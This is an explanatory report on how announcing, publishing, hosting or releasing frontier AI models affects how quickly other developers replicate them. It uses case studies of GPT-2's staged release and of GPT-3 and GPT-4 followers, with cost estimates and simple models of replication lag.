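# How the Form of Disclosure Affects How Quickly Others Replicate Frontier AI Capabilities

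## Forms of disclosure and how a replication lag is timed

When a developer builds an AI system more capable than any before it, others usually build something comparable within months or years. The form of disclosure is what the first developer, the leader, makes available. The leader can announce only the result, or it can also describe the method in a paper, sell access to the model over the internet, or post the model for anyone to download. Many developers combine these. The replication lag is the time from that disclosure until another developer, a follower, releases an equivalent.

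The lag matters because developers very often withhold a model to gain time. Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that many arguments for withholding rely on delay, which developers hope will slow harmful use and let defenders prepare. If others replicate the model just as soon either way, withholding it denies many people access for very little benefit.

### What training a frontier model takes

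A frontier model is among the most capable of its day. Nearly all such models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, images or other data, until the network performs well. Training requires compute (specialised chips and the electricity to run them for weeks or months), data, skilled people, and know-how about which designs, data mixtures and settings work at that scale.

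Compute is the largest development cost. In a 2024 cost model covering systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the research organisation Epoch AI put hardware at 47–67% of development cost, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures from those filings, research compute made up about 45% of all spending at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, compared with 15% and 23% for staff. Spending on compute varies greatly between developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, while OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026.

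Know-how is not a separate item in these accounts because developers acquire it mostly by spending on compute. The training run that produces the released model comes at the end of a long search. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that this run accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower who already knew what works could in principle skip much of that work.

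It is less clear whether followers actually skip it. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, but MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded from the training total. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide error bars. Followers could save a lot of compute by learning what the leader learned, but nobody has measured how much they do save.

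A developer needs all of these inputs together, which limits how much any disclosure can help. In Commey's model of how capabilities spread, a project with several prerequisites running in parallel is ready only when the slowest of them is. A published method doesn't help a group that is still waiting for chips, though it may greatly help one that has the chips and has been training the wrong thing.

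### What each form of disclosure supplies

The usual way to sort releases is by access to the system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. For studying replication, this ordering omits how much the developer discloses about its method. A developer can publish the full method without releasing the model, or serve the model to millions of users without explaining how it was trained.

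A follower learns from a bare announcement, such as a blog post with test scores, that a result is possible and roughly how good it is. This helps because much of the search described above goes into finding out which directions work at all. Denain and Wu list knowing that something can be done among the ways laggards save on experiments. Ben Cottier's case studies in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) include a strong example. Cottier judges that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers for a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, and mainly lacked the insight that one would be so useful. An announcement can provide that insight, but it doesn't remove any other obstacle.

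The most complete papers and technical reports describe the architecture, training procedure and hyperparameters, which can spare other developers much of the search for a method that works. Those developers still need compute, data and people who can keep a large training run from failing. Papers vary greatly in detail, so "published" can mean anything from full instructions to promotional material that cites other work but explains little of the method.

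Hosted access means that the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. A follower can test its own model against the outputs, study them for hints about how the leader built the system, or train on them directly, which is called distillation. In distillation, the outputs replace data, and some of the search, that the follower would otherwise have to pay for. The leader can monitor users or cut them off. Restricted access works the same way but is limited to selected organisations. Hosted access may also slow replication, since a company that only wants to use a capable model has less reason to train its own.

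Releasing a model's weights removes the need for others to train it at all. Anyone who downloads them has the capability that day and can modify it, and the developer cannot revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often call a model "open" when they have shared only the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates downloadable models, where the developer holds back some components, from fully open ones that come with source code, training data and documentation. A follower with only the weights has a copy of the model but has not learned how to make the next one from scratch. If it also has the code and data, it can rerun the training and test changes to it, provided it can pay for the compute.

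Running a downloaded model takes hardware too. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the very large open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Commey observes that a "downloadable" model is far from "usable" for anyone without a cluster of that size.

A staged release spreads any of these steps over time, for instance by putting out smaller versions first.

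### Routes to the same capability

Followers reach a frontier capability by different routes, and the measured lag depends on which ones count. Cottier's taxonomy for Rethink Priorities lists four routes: open publication, replication, incremental research and multiple discovery.

Cottier defines replication strictly, as training a model from random weights, with an architecture identical to the original's, and coming within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Cottier concedes that the 2% is somewhat arbitrary. For most purposes, replication can be defined slightly more loosely as training a new model by substantially the same method to substantially the same performance.

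Few developers with the means to replicate a model faithfully do so. A copy of last year's model attracts few customers and makes a dull paper, so they change something and aim for a better result. Cottier calls this incremental research, a relatively small change to an existing method that yields a comparable or better result. It counts as matching, or reaching the same level of capability by any method. A developer can also match a leading model without replicating it by distilling a model from its outputs. Matching will therefore tend to take less time than replication, and counting only faithful copies will underestimate how close the followers are.

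The looser standard also has a weakness, because whether two models are at "the same level" depends on the task. Equal scores on a benchmark show only that the models are equal on that benchmark. Commey gives the example of a model that can adequately substitute for another in finding software vulnerabilities but not in carrying out an intrusion unaided.

*Multiple discovery* occurs when two developers arrive at the same idea independently. *Parallel development* is slightly broader and covers any work towards the capability that was under way before the leader disclosed anything. It is the main difficulty in interpreting replication lags, because outsiders can't tell a parallel project from a fast imitation.

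Direct acquisition involves no training. The follower downloads weights the leader has posted, which Cottier calls open publication, or gets them through a leak or theft. Cottier set leaks and espionage aside because they did not seem to have mattered for the models in the study, which ran to 2022. That was reasonable, though a completely successful theft would leave little evidence for a researcher to find.

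### Starting and stopping the clock

Even with the standard settled, the measured lag depends heavily on which dates are used. For example, an invented laboratory, Alder, finishes training a model on 1 January, announces it on 1 April and opens it to users on 1 July. A second invented laboratory, Birch, finishes training a matching model on 1 October and publishes it on 1 February of the next year.

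| Clock starts when Alder | Stops when Birch finishes training | Stops when Birch publishes |
|---|---|---|
| finishes training | 9 months | 13 months |
| announces | 6 months | 10 months |
| opens the model to users | 3 months | 7 months |

The same events give six lags, ranging from three months to thirteen. All six are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. Alder's technical lead was the nine months between the two training dates. The effect of the announcement should be measured from April to October, when Birch has the capability. For a user waiting for a second supplier, the lag ends in February.

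Outsiders seldom learn when a developer finished training, so researchers measure most lags between public dates, which overstates the lag when the follower delays publishing its result. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind had its language model Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but described it only in December 2021. The lag is therefore seven or nineteen months, depending on which Gopher date is used. The first explicit replication of GPT-3 took 23 months.

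When a model is released in stages, Commey recommends recording four dates: when it is announced, when hosted access becomes available, when its weights become available, and when a particular kind of user can actually deploy it. The last date differs between a national laboratory and a small hospital, and public records rarely contain it.

The gap can also be timed without a disclosure date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling study of limits on AI development, uses *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. If Birch today has the capability Alder had in June, the calendar lag is the time since June. This measure suits ongoing comparisons between two developers or groups of developers (the broad measurements do something similar with threshold scores on benchmarks), but it doesn't show what the follower learned from any one release.

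### The counterfactual question

Suppose Birch began its project in March, Alder announced its model in April, and Birch had a matching model in October. The recorded lag would be six months, even though the announcement may have contributed nothing to Birch's work. The dates alone don't show how much longer Birch would have taken if Alder had disclosed less, which is what we need to know to measure the effect of disclosure.

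Commey's model helps to show why the answer varies so much. It treats the follower's routes as independent channels, each with a constant chance per month of delivering an adequate substitute. The follower takes whichever delivers first, so the rates add:

$$T = \min_j T_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $T_j$ is the time that route $j$ would take and $\lambda_j$ is its rate. Suppose a follower's own research would take twelve months on average, and distillation, if the leader offers hosted access, would also average twelve. With both routes open, the expected wait is six months, and closing off distillation doubles it to twelve. Now suppose there is a third route, such as a comparable open-weight release from somebody else, that averages four months. The expected wait is then 2.4 months with distillation and three months without it, so closing off distillation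 adds eighteen days rather than six months.

The assumption of independence is generous, and Commey lists it as an assumption. A published method does not race against the follower's own research. It speeds that research up. *Agreements Have a Clock* builds this in more directly, by splitting the follower's progress into two parts:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta \cdot \max(F - F_B,\ 0)$$

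$F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ is the follower's, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that closes each month because knowledge spreads from the leader. The further behind the follower is, the more it gains from this spread, and it gains nothing once it has overtaken the leader. The counterfactual question is how $F_B$ would have changed if $\delta$ had been smaller. The equation has no separate term for papers, hosted access or weights, so the effect of each on $\delta$ has to be estimated from evidence.

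Controlled evidence is scarce, and the closest available comes from contests. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared competitions in which entrants could see the leading solutions as they came in with competitions that hid them for an initial phase. It also compared the hidden and visible phases within the same competition. Phases with visible solutions produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval, which is decent evidence that seeing the best current solution speeds up a field. However, a new record may come from the leader as easily as from a rival catching up, so the factor of 2.3 does not translate into months of lag. Contests are also not much like an industry in which one entrant has a few hundred times the compute of another.

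Actual frontier models have no hidden phase to compare with. Developers also choose their form of disclosure for reasons related to the lag. A company that believes it is well ahead has more to lose by publishing, and one that is behind may give its weights away to win users. A short lag after an open release could therefore reflect which developers tend to release openly. Chips also get cheaper and methods improve, so some followers would have eventually matched the leader without its help. The most useful evidence in a case is often when a follower began work, along with what its staff have said about where the idea came from.

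## GPT-2 (2019): method published, weights released in stages

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper describing the model the same day but released the weights in stages over nearly nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Because the method was public from the first day, the case isolates fairly well how much time a developer gains by withholding only the weights, training code and data.

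OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The model could continue a few opening lines for about a page, often coherently. GPT-2's design was largely that of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, scaled up to more than ten times the data and parameters (roughly, weights). The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters.

### The release schedule

OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019) with the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text from it. OpenAI withheld the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code. By the time it released the largest version, others had released models of about the same size.

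| Date in 2019 | Newly downloadable model | Released by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | GPT-2, 355 million | OpenAI |
| 20 August | GPT-2, 774 million | OpenAI |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion | Two students at Brown University |
| September | CTRL, 1.6 billion | Salesforce |
| 5 November | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | OpenAI |

The last step, which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the same day, came 264 days after the announcement. (Early accounts give the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, a counting error that OpenAI later corrected.)

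OpenAI said it worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It admitted from the start that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it expected its strategy to initially limit the number of organisations that did so and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field and reports further reasons given by OpenAI staff. They wanted to change publication norms before models became really dangerous, so the decision was partly symbolic. They also thought Google was close behind. In January 2019, a Google blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, had listed "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible application. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this pushed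 OpenAI to frame the subject before Google did. Some parallel development was therefore already under way.

It is unclear when another group first had a working equivalent. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, but gave no dates. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) said in OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that they had been largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got. According to Shevlane, the language-software company Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 model shortly after the February announcement, so the lag before the first private replication could have been much shorter than the lag before the first public one.

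### Leahy's attempt

On 6 June, 112 days after the announcement, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and intended to post it. Leahy told Shevlane that the project took about 200 hours. He had never worked with a transformer, the type of neural network GPT-2 uses, before, and described OpenAI's released code as "basically 80% of what you need".

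Leahy nearly gave up for lack of compute. Google had given him free use of some of its AI chips, called TPUs, but they had too little memory. When Google's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned what he was trying to build, and they lent him a far larger machine. He estimated that the computing was worth around $43,000.

The resulting model was much worse than GPT-2. Leahy published corrected perplexity scores in *Addendum*, with help from OpenAI. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

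| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out details of the training, and he blamed the shortfall on differences in setup and hyperparameters. He had also let test data mix with training data, which made his first evaluation unreliable. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project called Grover, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data. A novice with the paper and enough chips could get the whole procedure running in 112 days and still fall far short of GPT-2's performance, so the 112 days are not a replication lag.

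Leahy never posted the model. He still leaned towards release after OpenAI's head of policy explained the possible misuses to him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then changed his mind at once by arguing that researchers should get used to letting a laboratory take its time. GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, the researcher said, but later systems might be far more dangerous.

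### OpenGPT-2

The first public model close to the full GPT-2 appeared on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown with no experience in language modelling, built it and posted the weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they did it.

The students first had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had disclosed that it collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", which served as a quality filter based on readers' votes. Reddit posts are public, so the students took an existing archive and extracted the links with more than three upvotes. They discarded videos, PDFs and Wikipedia pages (several standard tests use Wikipedia text), extracted the text from the remaining pages, and kept only English text. They then removed near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had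 published little about its cleaning process and didn't answer the students' messages, so they couldn't check whether their filters matched.

Gokaslan and Cohen took their training code from Grover, a model that Zellers and others at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built between April and late May to study machine-written fake news. The Grover team followed OpenAI in holding back its largest models at first, but it published its training code. Gokaslan and Cohen changed the code to match GPT-2's training objective, left the hyperparameters almost unchanged, and reused the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI's decision to withhold its own training code had therefore lost most of its effect by the end of May, because somebody else had published a good substitute.

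A single training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again provided the chips free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 of compute because the students trained ten models with different data and settings. The released model accounted for about a tenth of that total, a share close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI. Grover's settings already worked, and the first of the ten models was the best, so the extra runs produced nothing better. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

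OpenGPT-2 performed closely enough to the original to count as a replication in the looser sense. Gokaslan and colleagues reported similar perplexities on most datasets, and Shevlane describes the scores as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than the 774-million-parameter version's.

### What held replicators back

Compute was the main technical obstacle. The method was in the paper and the data was on the web, but Shevlane estimates that a training run cost $25,000 to $50,000, a small sum for a company but more than most students could afford. Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did with the same machine.

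Google removed that obstacle for commercial reasons. Developers must tailor a large model's code to particular chips, so each GPT-2 copy that ran on TPUs made it easier for the next customer to rent them. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for them. After the publicity around Leahy, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, the leading seller of rival chips, had its own reason to help and published its Megatron training code that summer.

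Several groups had enough compute but chose not to publish. Hugging Face announced in May that it would release nothing larger until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed the same schedule although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and Nvidia kept the weights of its own, larger model. Shevlane attributes much of this restraint to company managers, who can block a release, and public relations staff, who worry about the headlines. Universities have little such power over their researchers. One exception was Salesforce, which released its CTRL model.

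### Whether the staged release worked

Researchers immediately disagreed about the decision. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

The argument that staged release failed is that the paper gave others enough information to reproduce the model. Two beginners did so with borrowed chips, and Gokaslan and colleagues argued that an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same. OpenAI came close to conceding this when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller one, and motivated actors could replicate the rest.

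Withholding also gave people a reason to replicate. The Grover team built its own model after OpenAI offered it only limited access, and the Brown students began their replication because they wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it. The mystique of a forbidden model attracted Leahy. OpenAI shared the larger versions with four outside research groups. Wider access for researchers might have reduced the motive to build and publish copies, although each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. Solaiman cites a leak from 2022, when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion got out 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

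The staged release did, however, delay access to a comparable model. Shevlane judges it a "partial success", estimating that a malicious actor could not have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. An assistant professor at New York University had predicted that one person with enough compute could reproduce the results within a month or two, but the first good public copy took more than six months.

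That delay affected people who could not train a model themselves. A state agency could have paid for a training run in February, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill and resources. It is less clear how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not detect every threat. The delay may have prevented little harm simply because GPT-2 was not very dangerous.

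The release worked better as a trial of a norm than its critics acknowledged. Several companies waited for OpenAI, and Leahy withheld his model solely to support the norm. But such a norm has to hold among everyone able to train the model, and at a cost of $50,000, too many people could. Shevlane compares GPT-2 with GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which needed over 100 times as much compute and took others much longer to replicate.

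The 189 days to OpenGPT-2 are a reasonable estimate of how long withholding the weights delayed public access to a comparable model. They are much weaker evidence of the paper's effect. The Brown students depended on the paper, but Google was already working on similar models, and one critic placed GPT-2 "straight down the middle" of mainstream research. Nobody knows, therefore, how much later a public equivalent would have appeared if OpenAI had published nothing.

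### The falling cost of reproduction

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes figures that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published in January 2026. Karpathy puts the original training at 32 TPUs for 168 hours, at $8 per TPU-hour. He could now beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure over 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The yearly rate follows from the two totals:

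$$32 \times 168 \times 8 = 43{,}008, \qquad \frac{43{,}008}{73} \approx 589, \qquad 589^{1/7} \approx 2.5$$

The cost fell about 2.5-fold each year for seven years, mainly because training took fewer chip-hours. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of roughly 220, while the price per chip-hour fell by a factor of 2.7, to about $3 ($73 for 24 chip-hours). *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy's own account, attributes the drop to faster chips and better software, algorithms and training data, and suggests that the yearly rate is an underestimate.

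Karpathy's model matches GPT-2 but does not replicate it, because its design and data are different. Models with equal scores on one test can also perform differently on another. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) found that some home-trained models predicted test text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but did worse after further training to follow instructions. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained its models on far more data than the theoretical optimum, and that the extra data helped.

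The falling cost of training had little to do with the replications of 2019. With costs falling 2.5-fold a year, a $43,000 training run would have cost about $27,000 after 189 days, so the students still needed Google's free chips. The decline matters much more over longer periods. At the same rate, the cost would have dropped below $1,000, which a hobbyist could afford, a little over four years after the announcement.

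## GPT-3 and GPT-4: hosted access with and without a published method

OpenAI kept the weights of both GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) private and offered the models only through hosted access. It described in detail how it built GPT-3 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Judging by publicly known models, other developers matched GPT-4 at least as quickly as they had matched GPT-3, which suggests that a published method was not the main thing they needed.

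The two releases are hard to compare cleanly because the industry changed enormously in the three years between them. GPT-3 has also been studied much more. Cottier gives dates for it and also estimates how much each part of the disclosure helped others replicate it.

### What OpenAI disclosed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture apart from one change to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. The paper's main finding was that a model of this size could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training.

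OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists mostly of test results and a discussion of safety. OpenAI said it left out other details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Layer count, layer width and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" |
| Training data | Five named sources and their shares of the mixture | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
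| Hyperparameters | Batch size and learning rate for eight model sizes | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI did explain one GPT-4 technique in outline. It trained a series of much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

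$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss (its error in predicting text), $C$ is the training compute, and $c$ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Competitors couldn't reuse it, because OpenAI left out the fitted values and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

Competitors could still learn from the report. The prediction had held, so scaling up still improved performance at GPT-4's size. OpenAI also wrote that the model's exam results seemed to come mainly from its initial training on text and little from later training on human feedback, a useful hint about where to spend money. The scores also gave competitors a target. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, while the best comparable result from another developer was 70.7%.

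### GPT-3's followers

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven count as "GPT-3-like", and the other two were clearly weaker. To qualify as GPT-3-like, a model had to be a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every word) trained to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

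DeepMind finished Gopher, the first model to outperform GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and kept it private for another year. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reported that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, beat the best existing language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. The first successful explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. In between, several other developers built models of similar size but changed the language, the vocabulary or the scale.

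| Model | Developer | Made public | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Anyone |
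| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | August 2022 | Approved applicants |

A rival laboratory with ample chips and staff needed seven months to overtake OpenAI, while outside researchers waited roughly 23 months before they could download a comparable model.

Even 23 months is probably too short for the second question. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's threshold, with accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on average over the 14 benchmarks both developers used. Readers of the study objected that OPT-175B was noticeably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks. Cottier agreed that if he were starting again, he probably would not class it as a successful replication, and he later came to the same view of BLOOM. The first successful replication would then be either GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, after 26 months, or Meta's LLaMA of February 2023, after 33 months.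 In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had yet made a clearly better model available for anyone to download.

OpenAI's refusal to release the weights was one reason for these projects, as it had been with GPT-2. Meta and BigScience, an open collaboration started by the company Hugging Face, both said they released their models because restricted access kept academics from studying large models.

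### Why the copy was cheaper

Cottier also estimated what the original and the copy cost. The ranges are his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

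The figures for the final run rest on public information about chips and training time. The totals are much less certain, because Cottier assumed, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, that a project spends about three times as much on compute overall as on its final run. The totals therefore aren't independent evidence of how much searching Meta avoided by reading OpenAI's paper.

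Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better hardware and better use of it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the newer A100, which reaches 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent. The developers' papers also imply that OpenAI got 21% of its chips' theoretical peak and Meta 47%, according to Cottier, who warns that laboratories may measure this differently. Multiplying the two improvements gives

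$$\frac{312}{125} \times \frac{47}{21} \approx 5.6$$

The new chips had nothing to do with OpenAI's disclosure. Anyone who waited two years would have had them.

A follower's own publication then cut the cost again. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study of how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. It found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For GPT-3 that gives

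$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a model with only 15 billion parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on 1.17 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (15 \times 10^9) \times (1.17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{23}$$

That is a third of the compute. The smaller model also takes less engineering skill to train and costs less to run. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task, and the finding came too late for OPT-175B. But it made replication easier for later teams, and OpenAI did not control whether DeepMind published it.

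### What held followers back

Cottier ranks compute as the largest obstacle and expertise in machine learning and engineering as the second largest. He estimates that a typical GPT-3-like project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81), and about 31 times as much on compute as on collecting the raw text (7 to 97). Salaries understate how hard it was to get the expertise, because very few people had trained a model of that size and a newcomer might not have been able to hire them at any ordinary wage.

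Money and expertise can partly replace each other. Cottier thinks that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because the project could afford hardly any mistakes. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training billion-parameter models could have managed it. The intervals around both budgets are wide ($0.5–5 million and $3–30 million), but it seems right that a follower with more money can afford more failed attempts and so depends less on knowing the method in advance.

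EleutherAI, an independent research group without much money or a large staff, set out to replicate GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student. The group used free chips from Google until those proved insufficient, and then better ones donated by CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that performed clearly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, the model's main developer, estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspects that this is too optimistic, because a full-scale attempt would have brought problems that EleutherAI never had to face. Two students had managed to copy GPT-2 using donated chips, but EleutherAI had not matched GPT-3 after a year and a half of work with them.

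BigScience got further with about $3.4 million worth of compute from French research agencies. Cottier ranks such sponsorship second among the factors that sped up GPT-3's spread, after publicity about its capabilities and ahead of free software for training large models. He was 85% confident that by May 2022 no academic group, independent collective, very small company or state laboratory had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model on its own.

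Google and DeepMind, in Cottier's judgement, mainly lacked the conviction that such a model would be worth the money.

### Training code and other parts of the method

OpenAI published GPT-3's design but not the software that trained it, and that software is hard to write because a model of this size doesn't fit on one chip. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues had to store 2.5 tebibytes of parameters and related training data on chips with 16 gibibytes of memory per core. They needed at least 160 cores just to hold the model, and those cores had to exchange results constantly without leaving one another idle.

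Nvidia filled this gap with Megatron-LM, the training code it had first published in 2019. In April 2021 the company's researchers released a much improved version with a paper on training across thousands of chips. The new version combines three ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation among several chips, pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the network to different chips, and data parallelism trains several copies of the model on different text. OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all relied heavily on Megatron-LM. Black found it frustrating to modify but "really fast". Meta and AI21 Labs had plenty of engineers, so free code evidently helped well-funded companies as well as volunteers.

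Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022) estimates what each part of the method was worth to these followers.

| Part of the method | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved 8% of a replicator's compute (1–20%) |
| Training code | No | Would have saved EleutherAI two months (1–6) and Meta two weeks (1–6) |
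| Large dataset and the code to process it | No | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks (1–10) |

The figure for hyperparameters is a guess, though the method behind it is reasonable. One industry researcher guessed that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of total compute, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier's own first guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which came to 16%. He then halved the result, because followers could have borrowed settings from other published models if OpenAI had kept GPT-3's secret. The study's estimates are also sometimes inconsistent. *Publication decisions for large language models* puts the time EleutherAI saved by using the published hyperparameters at two weeks, while the study's summary gives a month.

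Errors of this size are small compared with the 23-month lag. The missing training code accounts for about two weeks of Meta's delay. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days from the start of the project to a finished model, then about four months to publish it, so roughly 16 of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. OPT-175B's lag mostly reflects how long it took for a company with enough chips to decide that a public copy of GPT-3 was worth making.

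Waiting also made replication easier, because Meta could use the improved Megatron-LM and part of a large text collection that EleutherAI had assembled and published. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which followers' datasets, tools and smaller models gradually supply what the leader held back. A developer can't stop this by withholding its own code, though Cottier thinks developers could slow it by keeping tools and datasets private as well as models.

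### The API and the surge of attention

OpenAI tried to limit attention to the GPT-3 paper. It skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and the paper discusses the model's weaknesses at length. For about six weeks after the paper's release on 28 May 2020, this worked, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of the level they later reached.

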